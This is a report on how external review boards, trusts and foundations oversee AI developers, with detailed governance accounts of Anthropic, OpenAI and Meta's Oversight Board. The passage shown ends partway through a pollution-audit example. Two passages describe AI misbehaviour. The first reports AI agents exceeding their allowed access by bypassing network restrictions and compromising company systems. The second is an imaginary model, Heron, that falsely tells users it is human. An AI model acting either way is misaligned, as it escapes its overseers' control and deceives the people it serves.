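# External boards and panels that review an AI system against ethical benchmarks

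## What an external ethics review of an AI system involves

In an external ethics review, people outside the team that built an AI system check whether it meets stated ethical standards before it moves to its next stage of development or use. Some AI companies have set up boards, panels or trusts to carry out these reviews. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists four American states that passed laws on independent checks of AI during 2026, ranging from a feasibility study in Virginia to compulsory yearly audits in Illinois. Most review arrangements let outsiders examine a system and comment on it, but very few give them the power to stop it.

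A review board, or panel, is a standing body, independent of the development team, that judges an AI system or its developer against stated standards. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) uses a broader definition, "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", which also includes committees of the company's own employees.

The board applies an ethical benchmark, which is a stated standard of conduct with a test and a pass mark. "Be honest with users" is a principle that becomes a benchmark once somebody specifies what counts as dishonesty, how to test for it and how much is too much. Without those details, two reviewers can study the same system and reach opposite but defensible verdicts.

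Several other bodies do work that looks similar to an external ethics review. A company's safety team tests the model and fixes the problems it finds. It usually knows the model better than any outsider will, but it reports to managers who want to release the product. The board of directors can stop almost anything, but it governs the whole company, and ethics is only one of its many concerns. A regulator gets its power from statute, so companies cannot opt out, though it has authority only within its own jurisdiction.

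Third-party evaluators are the easiest to confuse with a review board, but they only test models or examine evidence, and somebody else decides what happens next. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluators of this kind at the leading AI companies, where auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims. The licensed "independent verification organizations" that Kalkar and colleagues discuss are also third-party evaluators. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports one such arrangement at the developer of the Claude models. Permanent access lets evaluators learn far more, but does not by itself give them a say in decisions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that different parties currently hold the ability to build, the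 ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure connecting them. A review board with real authority would connect the last two.

### The stages of development

A board that reviews a system "before its next stage" needs to know what the stages are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out the usual sequence. Developers collect and clean data, then pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces an unrefined base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones, and alternate training with testing until the results meet their specification. They then combine the model with other components into a usable system. ChatGPT, for example,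 is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers then deploy the system and continue to monitor and update it.

These steps overlap in practice, so someone has to decide where to place a stage gate (a point that a system may not pass until a review is complete). That decision determines what the board can examine. Before pretraining, the board can examine only a plan, a dataset and a set of promised safeguards, because there is no model to test yet. After release, there is plenty to test, but the system keeps changing, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

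Deployment can be public or internal. Internal deployment, which is less visible and easy to overlook, is a company's use of its own model before or without public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal systems are often configured differently from public ones, have privileged access and do high-stakes work, and that they lack the public scrutiny that pushes companies to fix released products.

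Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A board that met only before public releases would have had no occasion to review this internal activity.

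### One review from start to finish

Suppose a company has finished training a language model, Heron, and plans to sell it as a companion app for adults. Its contract with a review board forbids the sale until the board has completed a review. (The example and its figures are imaginary.) One of the board's benchmarks covers honesty about being a machine. The standard is that the app must not output a claim to be human when a user sincerely asks. The test is 2,000 conversations in which a tester asks this question, and the pass mark allows at most four failures, or 0.2 per cent.

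The company submits a description of the product, the exact version of the model and its own test results, which show three failures, few enough for Heron to pass. But board members read the transcripts and notice that every conversation ends within ten exchanges, whereas people may talk to a companion app for hours. They ask an outside evaluator to run 500 long conversations. Thirty-one of them, or 6.2 per cent, contain a failure.

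An extra test like this one can lead to a dispute over who chooses the test. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that the evaluator write a plan before testing starts. The plan would name the question, the system version, the intended use, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion, and the evaluator would document and justify any change to it. Without such a plan, either side could choose the method that suits it after seeing the results. They also recommend that reports separate planned tests from later exploration, so the report would label the 500 long conversations as an addition to the plan.

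The board now compares the evidence with the benchmark. It could approve the release, approve it with conditions, hold it, or find that the evidence is insufficient to support a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues treat that last finding as legitimate when it is well supported, because a company could otherwise gain by withholding information. Here the evidence is sufficient and shows that the system falls short of the benchmark, so the board holds the release.

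The company disputes nine of the failures because the user had asked the app to play a human character, so the question was arguably part of the game. The board agrees and drops them. The remaining 22 are still far above the limit, so the company retrains the model and requests another test.

The new test must be large enough to reveal a failure rate above the limit. If the true rate were 0.4 per cent, double the limit, a run of 500 conversations would still show no failures about one time in seven. So the evaluator runs 2,000 long conversations and finds two failures. A model at double the limit would have two or fewer failures only about one time in seventy. The evaluator also checks whether the retraining has damaged related abilities, such as the app's ability to play fictional characters for users who want that.

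The board approves this version for release as this product. Under the rule that Kalkar and colleagues propose, a finding applies only to the version, users and setting that the evaluator examined, so the approval would not carry over if the company later built a homework tutor on Heron.

After the evaluation, someone has to decide who sees the results. Under the proposed scheme, the company and an oversight body would receive the full report, and the public would get a short statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. That statement would not have to disclose the 31 failures that held up the release.

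Actual reviews are seldom this orderly. According to Brundage and colleagues, reviewers get access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. In Heron's case, if the contract had limited the scope to the company's own 2,000 conversations, that alone would have let the app go on sale unchanged.

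### Five design questions

Schuett and colleagues group the choices in designing such a board into five areas: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, its decision-making (including whether its decisions should bind the company), and the resources it needs.

An external board's possible responsibilities include advising the directors, overseeing releases, interpreting the company's principles and protecting whistleblowers. Heron's board has a narrow role, so an engineer who suspected colleagues of altering test results to make them look better might not think to contact it.

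A review board that is a separate legal entity is harder for the company to pressure and can have a contract with it. A committee of employees can get information more easily, but senior management can disband it.

Membership covers how members are appointed and removed, how many there are, and their expertise, hours and pay. None of the external boards that existed when the source paper was written seemed to require full-time work, which matters when a review depends on someone reading 2,000 transcripts.

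Decision-making rules cover quorums and voting methods, and the paper argues that setting the thresholds too high can tilt a board towards inaction. A contract can make the board's decisions binding, but the board cannot force the company to comply, and the worst legal consequence of ignoring its decisions is liability for breach of that contract.

A board's resources are money, information and outside expertise. Without the budget to hire an evaluator, Heron's board would have suspected a problem with long conversations but been unable to measure it.

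The paper dates from April 2023, before most of the bodies now operating were set up, including Anthropic's trust, and before the 2025 reorganisation that kept OpenAI under the control of its original nonprofit. It identifies only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which ruled on Facebook and Instagram posts, not on whether to release a model. The paper's five questions are less dated than its examples, but none covers what the board should measure a system against, even though the paper mentions how hard it is to say how fair is fair enough.

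### The case for outsiders and the charge of ethics washing

Without outside review, the people who built an AI system and stand to profit from it also judge it. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given that approach's record in other industries. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

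The developers' own statements are harder to discount. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a race to the bottom spurred by commercial incentives can make AI's risks more acute. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies describe intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

Voluntary disclosure does not solve the problem either. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) concludes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that a report's length does not show that it is complete.

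External reviewers can be independent of a company in a way its own staff cannot easily be, but they have usually had less access to its systems. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by people then at Google, noted that external auditors usually arrived after launch, when a system had already affected people, and could examine only its outputs. Employees could see training data and unfinished models, measure a product against the company's declared principles, and recommend abandoning it before launch. This was a fair description of 2020 and a reasonable argument for internal review, but it mainly concerns access, which a company can choose to grant to outsiders.

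A more damaging doubt is that a board may make a company look credible without changing what it does. Critics call this ethics washing, by analogy with greenwashing. Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024), in *Digital ethicswashing*, define it as misleading communication that creates an impression of ethical AI without substantive ethical theory, argument or application. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, compares it to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor, because the company appears to take a worry seriously but then dismisses it with a "meaningless kitemark" (a British quality stamp).

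It remains hard to establish how common ethics washing is. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) found the word "ethics" or a variant in only 16 of 424 articles on OpenAI's website. In 2024 the articles used "ethics" seven times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. The paper interprets this as a narrowing of the company's public language, which seems right. But it is weak evidence of ethics washing, since a company that hardly mentions ethics can't be using the word much to deflect criticism, and word counts cannot show whether the work it calls safety is serious.

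The best-known collapses of ethics boards are not clear evidence that such boards are merely decorative. Google closed its 2019 advisory council within about a week, and most of Axon's ethics board resigned in protest in 2022. Both collapses embarrassed the companies, whereas a purely decorative board would more likely last for years and attract no attention.

A board can also do harm even when everyone involved is sincere. Schuett and colleagues point out that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to catch what they miss, which is dangerous when the board has time for only a brief review.

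None of this makes ethical review worthless in principle, and Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against dismissing ethics altogether because companies have abused the word. It is more useful to ask what a given board has changed. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone has ever used or tested the board's power to stop a project, and how many decisions changed after a challenge. They give more weight to the number of changed decisions, because a challenge that works early makes a stop unnecessary. For Heron, the only such change would be to one product, which was retrained before it went on sale.

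## Where a review board gets its legal power

A review board can stop an AI system only if the people who control the company have given up some of their control. They may just ask for advice, or they may go as far as letting outsiders choose the directors. The table lists five legal forms, starting with the one a company can escape most easily.

| Legal form | Who creates it | Who can overrule it | Who can abolish it |
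| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory council | Management | Management | Management |
| Contract with a separate entity | The company and that entity | The company, if it accepts liability for breach | Either side, on the contract's terms |
| Committee of the board of directors | The directors | The full board | The full board |
| Trust that appoints directors | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders, if the trust's terms allow it | Whoever the trust's terms name |
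| Controlling foundation | Founders, who give it the controlling shares or build the company beneath it | Nobody inside the company; courts and public authorities in limited cases | Its own board, within the limits of charity law |

The order reflects how firmly each form binds the company, not how closely the reviewers examine a given model. Heron's review board gets its power only from a contract, but it reads transcripts and delays a product. Trustees who appoint a company's directors could control its future without seeing a test result.

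### Advisory councils and contracts

Management can quickly set up or close an advisory council. The members have no legal claim if the company ignores them, so they can only try to persuade it, go public if their terms allow it, or resign. Google's 2019 council and Axon's ethics board were both advisory. If Heron's reviewers had been advisers, the company could have read about the 31 failures and still sold the app.

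A contract makes the company liable if it ignores the board, but that liability may be small, because courts in common-law countries usually award only compensation for the other side's loss. If Heron went on sale in breach of the agreement, the review board would lose almost nothing, and the users the app deceived would not be parties to the contract. The agreement could set a large sum payable on breach, but courts may refuse to enforce it if it looks like a punishment. The agreement would also have to restrict the company's right to end it, or the company could give notice before any review it expected to fail.

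Meta put money into an irrevocable trust to protect its Oversight Board from corporate pressure, and the trustees must use that money to support the board. The trust owns a limited liability company, which employs the staff, signs contracts with the board's members and provides the board's services to Meta under another contract. Because the members work for the trust's company, Meta cannot dismiss one of them over an unwelcome ruling. Meta also cannot change the board's charter without the consent of the trustees and the board.

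In the Oversight Board's charter, Meta promises to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so could break the law, but the board's advice on wider policy is not binding. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends a similar division for AI companies, which would have to respond publicly to both rulings and advice. Yoshino and Lemos are members of the board, so they have an interest in its reputation, though they call it a work in progress.

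The trust and its company protect the reviewers from Meta but give them no power over it. The board has no voting shares and appoints no directors, and Meta decides whether to add money when the trust runs low. The arrangement has also been tested only on low-stakes decisions so far. Restoring a deleted post does Meta almost no harm, whereas a developer that holds back a flagship AI model could lose its lead over competitors. A company that reliably restores posts might still fight an order to shelve a model.

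### Committees of the board of directors

Corporate law gives directors the authority to control a company, so they don't need a contract. They can delegate part of that authority to a committee, whose orders then bind managers just as the full board's would. A chief executive who released a model against the committee's orders could be fired.

But the full board can usually narrow the committee's remit, replace its members or dissolve it, all by an ordinary vote. The committee's members are also directors, with legal duties to the company whose product they are reviewing. In an ordinary company, those duties mainly serve the shareholders' financial interests.

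Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, lists three things for its directors to balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

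This form protects directors who give up some profit for safety, since a shareholder would struggle to prove that they neglected their duty. It does much less to restrain directors who choose profit. The law requires them to balance the two but doesn't set how much weight each gets, and in Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders with a sizeable holding can sue over the balance they strike. So a committee's independence depends heavily on who appoints the directors.

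### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has given a trust the power to appoint most of its directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as the company's outside lawyers, describe how it works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It is a "purpose trust", which means its trustees manage it to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people. That aim matches the company's public purpose. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which has almost no financial value but carries the right to elect directors. In 2023 the trust could elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise as time passed or as the company raised more money.

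The business ethicist Ewan Kingston writes that trust-appointed directors became a majority on 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis. The board now has seven seats, and the trust has the right to fill four of them.

A trust with the right to appoint most of a company's directors may not always have a majority on the board. The pseudonymous analyst loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who held each seat in early October 2026. The trust had appointed three directors, but its fourth seat had been empty since a resignation in May. Shareholders had elected the other three directors, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president. The chief executive would normally have had the deciding vote if the six had split evenly, so the trust could not count on outvoting management while its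 fourth seat was empty.

The trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic chose the first group, and serving trustees now choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a form of accountability, because trustees have to satisfy their peers every year. The short terms also make it easy to drop a dissenter quietly by not renewing their term.

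Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 created a second centre of control. Under the registration statement, a holding company owned by the seven co-founders receives a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock cannot dilute the share's vote. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

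Public investors therefore cannot outvote the founders, and neither group can elect most of the board. This protects the trust from a hostile fund that buys stock to weaken it. It also makes the trust's security more dependent on the founders' goodwill. How much more depends on whether shareholders can override the trust.

In 2023 Morley and colleagues disclosed three ways to change the powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on an amendment. Until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could also agree on one. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the powers without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues called "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The required majority was to grow over time, but they did not give a figure. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's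 Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

According to loops, the company's certificate of incorporation in force in October 2026 had no provision for overruling the trust, and the trust's special stock could not be converted into ordinary shares without the trust's consent. He inferred that the power to overrule the trust must lie in the trust agreement, which was unpublished. A separate voting agreement that may constrain which directors the trust appoints was also unpublished.

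The registration statement appeared later that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from reading it that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive a separate class of stock, Class E, which votes only on certain limited matters. If he is right, outside investors cannot force the trust out on their own, but the people who run the company and work for it could together remove this check on it.

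Even a perfectly secure trust would have only indirect influence over the decision to release a model. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026, citing the filing), so they act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but that power seems to be indirect. The company must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and loops presumes that the warning is meant to let the trust respond through its directors.

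An ordinary release might not reach the directors at all. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, quotes Kevin Frazier, an AI law specialist at the University of Texas, who had not seen any explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such a decision. Frazier also calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trust depends on its members' character more than most boards do, because its rules leave so much to their judgement.

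Yoshino and Lemos complain that Anthropic's trust operates in "near-total opacity", with an unpublished agreement and override powers that few people understand. In 2023, Anthropic's lawyers defended the trust by first arguing that AI companies lack the kind of legal restraints that apply to other powerful technologies. The founders believed they could lead on safety only if they also succeeded commercially, so they wanted a structure that investors would accept. The lawyers call the trust a "modest experiment", and because nobody had tried this structure before, the founders also wanted a way to correct it.

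That argument is a reasonable case for having an override, but it hardly justifies leaving the public to guess at its terms for three years. Nobody can judge how independent trustees are without knowing who can overrule them. Most of the criticism predates the registration statement, which at least made the balance of votes much clearer.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later built a business under it. When it reorganised that business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in control. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed course after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Delaware's attorney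 general had standing to intervene because she represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. In this case the beneficiaries were all of humanity, because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions on which the state agreed not to object, and Delaware obtained nearly identical ones. Under the first, the foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The foundation's control comes from this stock rather than from its 26 per cent financial stake. The company also needs the foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells itself or creates any other stock with a vote on directors.

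The foundation may still choose to give up its Class N stock. Before it consents to a change of control, it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice, and the attorney general may hire experts to examine the plan at the foundation's expense. The memorandum does not include a veto, so an attorney general who disliked the plan would have to rely on the state's general powers over charities.

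Another condition requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. On paper, this goes well beyond the usual duty of a public benefit corporation to balance several interests, which is all that Anthropic's filing describes for its own directors.

The rule is hard to apply. A launch date affects both safety and revenue, so much depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring, notes that OpenAI has not published its interpretation. The rule also bans a motive, which is hard to prove, and the mission can support opposite conclusions. A director might sincerely argue that an early release serves humanity by paying for safety research or by keeping a less careful competitor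 out of the lead.

The foundation's most direct power over a model belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. The company's directors cannot dissolve the committee because it is part of the foundation's board. The memorandum requires a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the applicable risk thresholds would allow the release.

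That last clause matters because OpenAI sets the thresholds itself, in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. Under that policy, according to Stokel-Walker, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The clause lets the committee object to the thresholds themselves, so it doesn't have to approve every model that meets them.

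The committee's powers are more solid than their legal basis. They come from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024, and the same board could presumably amend it. OpenAI has promised to give the California Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but it has not promised to ask for permission.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified about its use of this power in May 2026 in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". Kolter added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and that this had also delayed a model. He said the company had not pushed back.

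Few review boards of any kind can point to as much. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A delay is easier for a company to accept than a refusal, and OpenAI's lack of resistance could mean either that it respects the committee or that the committee has not yet asked for anything very expensive.

Not For Private Gain accepts that OpenAI has kept several of its promises, including the one about the power to halt releases. It mostly questions whether the committee has the capacity to use that power. The members are part-time directors, and the paper found no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although the foundation had hired people to give away money. The foundation still had no chief executive in September 2026. The memorandum obliges the company to supply the staff and resources that the foundation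 reasonably needs, and lets the foundation's board settle any dispute about how much that is. The foundation therefore has a remedy if the committee is short of staff, but has apparently not used it.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may have explained why in his testimony at the trial. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He was answering a question about safety research, so the critics may be reading too much into the remark. Still, a chair who saw the foundation chiefly as a donor would have little reason to hire inspectors for it.

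The other main complaint was that the two boards had almost the same members. When the report came out, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards, and each runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer. Directors with two seats must take yearly training on their separate duties, but training cannot do much about the basic problem that they oversee themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

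The memorandum required OpenAI's foundation to appoint, within a year, a second director who does not also sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment adds expertise and independence from the company, but the two foundation-only directors still cannot outvote the colleagues who sit on both boards.

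The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, with the first due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain wanted that report to cover how the committee had used its powers, what staff it had, and what it knew about the events leading up to that summer's Hugging Face incident. The critics also asked for confirmation that the foundation would keep control after a stock market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. But the memorandum requires only a public account of progress, so OpenAI could comply without addressing any of these points.

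If OpenAI broke its promises, the attorney general could take it to court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. Having a public enforcer is the clearest legal advantage of OpenAI's arrangement over Anthropic's. For Anthropic's trust, Morley and colleagues mention enforcement only by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. An attorney general can protect the foundation's right to act, but cannot make its directors willing to use that right or ensure that their decisions last. The nonprofit's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days.

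### Companies that foundations have controlled for decades

Foundation control is new in AI but familiar in Denmark. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk, and the Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer, each with a minority of the capital and a majority of the votes. Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, compared foundation-owned Danish companies with companies under other owners. The foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and had more stable ownership.

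This is decent evidence that a foundation can keep control of a company for a long time without ruining the business, which should reassure investors who fear that a mission will hurt their returns. Part of the difference may come from selection, because founders tend to leave foundations companies that are already doing well. Survival and low debt are signs of a patient owner, but a patient owner can still be careless about safety, and the researchers measured nothing that would show whether a company had held back a harmful product.

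The Danish foundations also face an easier choice than OpenAI's. Carlsberg's profits fund the scientific research its foundation exists to support, so selling beer and serving the mission seldom conflict. The OpenAI Foundation likewise funds its grants from its OpenAI stake, which Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. But its mission also requires it to restrain the company, and a long delay to an important model could shrink the foundation's endowment. Anthropic's trust avoids this conflict because its stock has no economic rights.

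Danish foundations sometimes use their power forcefully. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk's chairman and its other independent directors agreed to leave after a dispute with the foundation, which wanted to replace board members faster as the company lost ground in the market for obesity drugs. The foundation got what it wanted within weeks. But it acted as an owner impatient with a struggling business, and no foundation has yet used its power as forcefully to make a successful company sell less.

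In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) found that Danish foundation-owned companies performed better financially when there was more distance between the foundation's leadership and the company's, for instance through separate boards. They studied profit, but the likely reason also applies to safety at OpenAI, where the boards overlap. Directors who have already approved a launch plan for the company are badly placed to judge it again for the foundation.

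## Who appoints, removes and pays the reviewers

A review board with strong legal powers may still hesitate to use them if the company chose its members and decides whether they stay. The company rarely needs to give an order, because reviewers can guess which verdicts will get them invited back. Fees and the prospect of later work can have the same effect, as can investors or donors who fund both the company and the board. Safeguards exist for all of these pressures, but they get harder to apply when few people are qualified to review.

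### Choosing the members

A company usually has to arrange the first appointments itself, because the board does not exist yet, but it can let someone else choose the members. Schuett and colleagues report that Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, appointed its ethics board directly, whereas Meta set up a special committee to form the Oversight Board. They favour a committee, because choosing well takes time and expertise.

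Google closed its advisory council on 4 April 2019, before it had met, because of objections to its first appointments. It had announced the eight members on 26 March, and planned four meetings a year and a published summary of the discussions. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, because Google's staff had protested a year earlier against Google's own work on military drones. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, announced his resignation on Twitter.

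Once the dispute began, Google had no good option. If it had removed James at its employees' request, the other members would have learned that they too could lose their seats for being unpopular. If it had kept her, more members might have left. An outside appointing committee could have consulted staff and critics first, and Google would have found it easier to defend a choice it had not made. The committee might still have chosen James, since it could reasonably want conservative views on the council.

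Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if it picks its own new members, because the company could otherwise change the board's direction over time. At the Oversight Board, anyone may suggest candidates, and a committee of members vets them. The company can still keep some influence. Meta, for example, appoints the trustees who formally appoint the Oversight Board's members.

### Terms and removal

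A member who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. The simplest safeguard is a long, non-renewable term. The Oversight Board's members serve three-year terms and can renew twice, while Anthropic's trustees serve one year at a time.

In July 2026 Yoshino and Lemos proposed minimum terms for bodies that review AI companies. Funding would be irrevocable, so a company could not take it back after an unwelcome decision. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms and could be removed only for cause (a stated reason such as misconduct). The body would also control its own membership.

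Staggered terms end at different times, so no one can replace the whole board at once. On a board of nine with six-year terms, three seats might open every two years. A hostile management that gained control of appointments would need two rounds to choose a majority.

Schuett and colleagues suggest similar limits on removal. Removing a member would require both a special majority and a special reason, and the substance of a member's decisions would not count as one. These rules protect individual members, but a company could still close the whole board, as Google did. Irrevocable funding at least lets the board keep meeting and publishing after the company loses interest.

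The proposal comes from Oversight Board members who already serve on similar terms and want others to adopt them. The Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to AI developers, repeated the call in October. But the recent history of an American government board supports their position on removal.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether US counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. It has five seats and can see classified information. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, written during the Biden administration, recommended it as a model for supervising the government's secret uses of AI, but also described its weaknesses. Only the chair worked full time, and the other members were paid by the day, for a limited number of days a year. Just one member had ever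 completed a six-year term, and vacancies had often left the board without a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, one of them identified as a technologist.

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the three Democratic members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left one member, because another seat was already empty. The board needed three for a quorum, so it could no longer open investigations or adopt reports.

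Two of the dismissed members, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, sued. The law that set up the board gives members six-year terms but does not list the grounds on which a president may remove them. In May 2025 a federal district judge ruled the dismissals unlawful, reasoning that members could not supervise the executive if the president could fire them at will. An appeals court suspended his order in July while the government appealed. An explicit list of grounds for removal would have given the two members a stronger case, though American courts have become less willing to let Congress restrict a president's power to dismiss officials. A private contract between a company and a review board avoids that constitutional problem.

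Because of the quorum rule, the loss of three people closed the whole agency. A contract for AI reviews should set out what happens when too few members remain to vote. A company has a reason to get the seats filled if its product must wait for the board's answer, but it gains from every vacancy if the product may go on sale whenever the board fails to answer in time.

### Fees and the next contract

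Board members whose own positions are secure may still rely on outside evaluators who need the company's business. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies as evidence that this dependence matters. One agency charged the companies it rated, while the other charged investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

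One partial remedy is payment in advance, which a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and rating agencies required. A company that has already paid cannot withhold the fee after a bad result, but it can hire someone else next time. American law also restricts what else auditors may sell to the companies they audit, which stops a profitable consulting contract from depending on a friendly audit.

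A reviewer paid by the company it reviews may do little checking, as the certification of breast implants in Europe shows. Under European rules, manufacturers hired a private certifier of their choice. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which visited its premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. PIP's staff hid the evidence that they were filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

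PIP's payments may not have made TÜV lenient. PIP deceived TÜV, and in 2017 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices unless they saw signs of a problem. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021. Whatever TÜV's motives, a certifier that competes for manufacturers' business has little reason to do more than the rules require. The EU now requires unannounced inspections at least once every five years, but manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

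### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a more thorough remedy in industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Under existing safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence if they filed false reports.

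These safeguards did not work. Auditors and people at the plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

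- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
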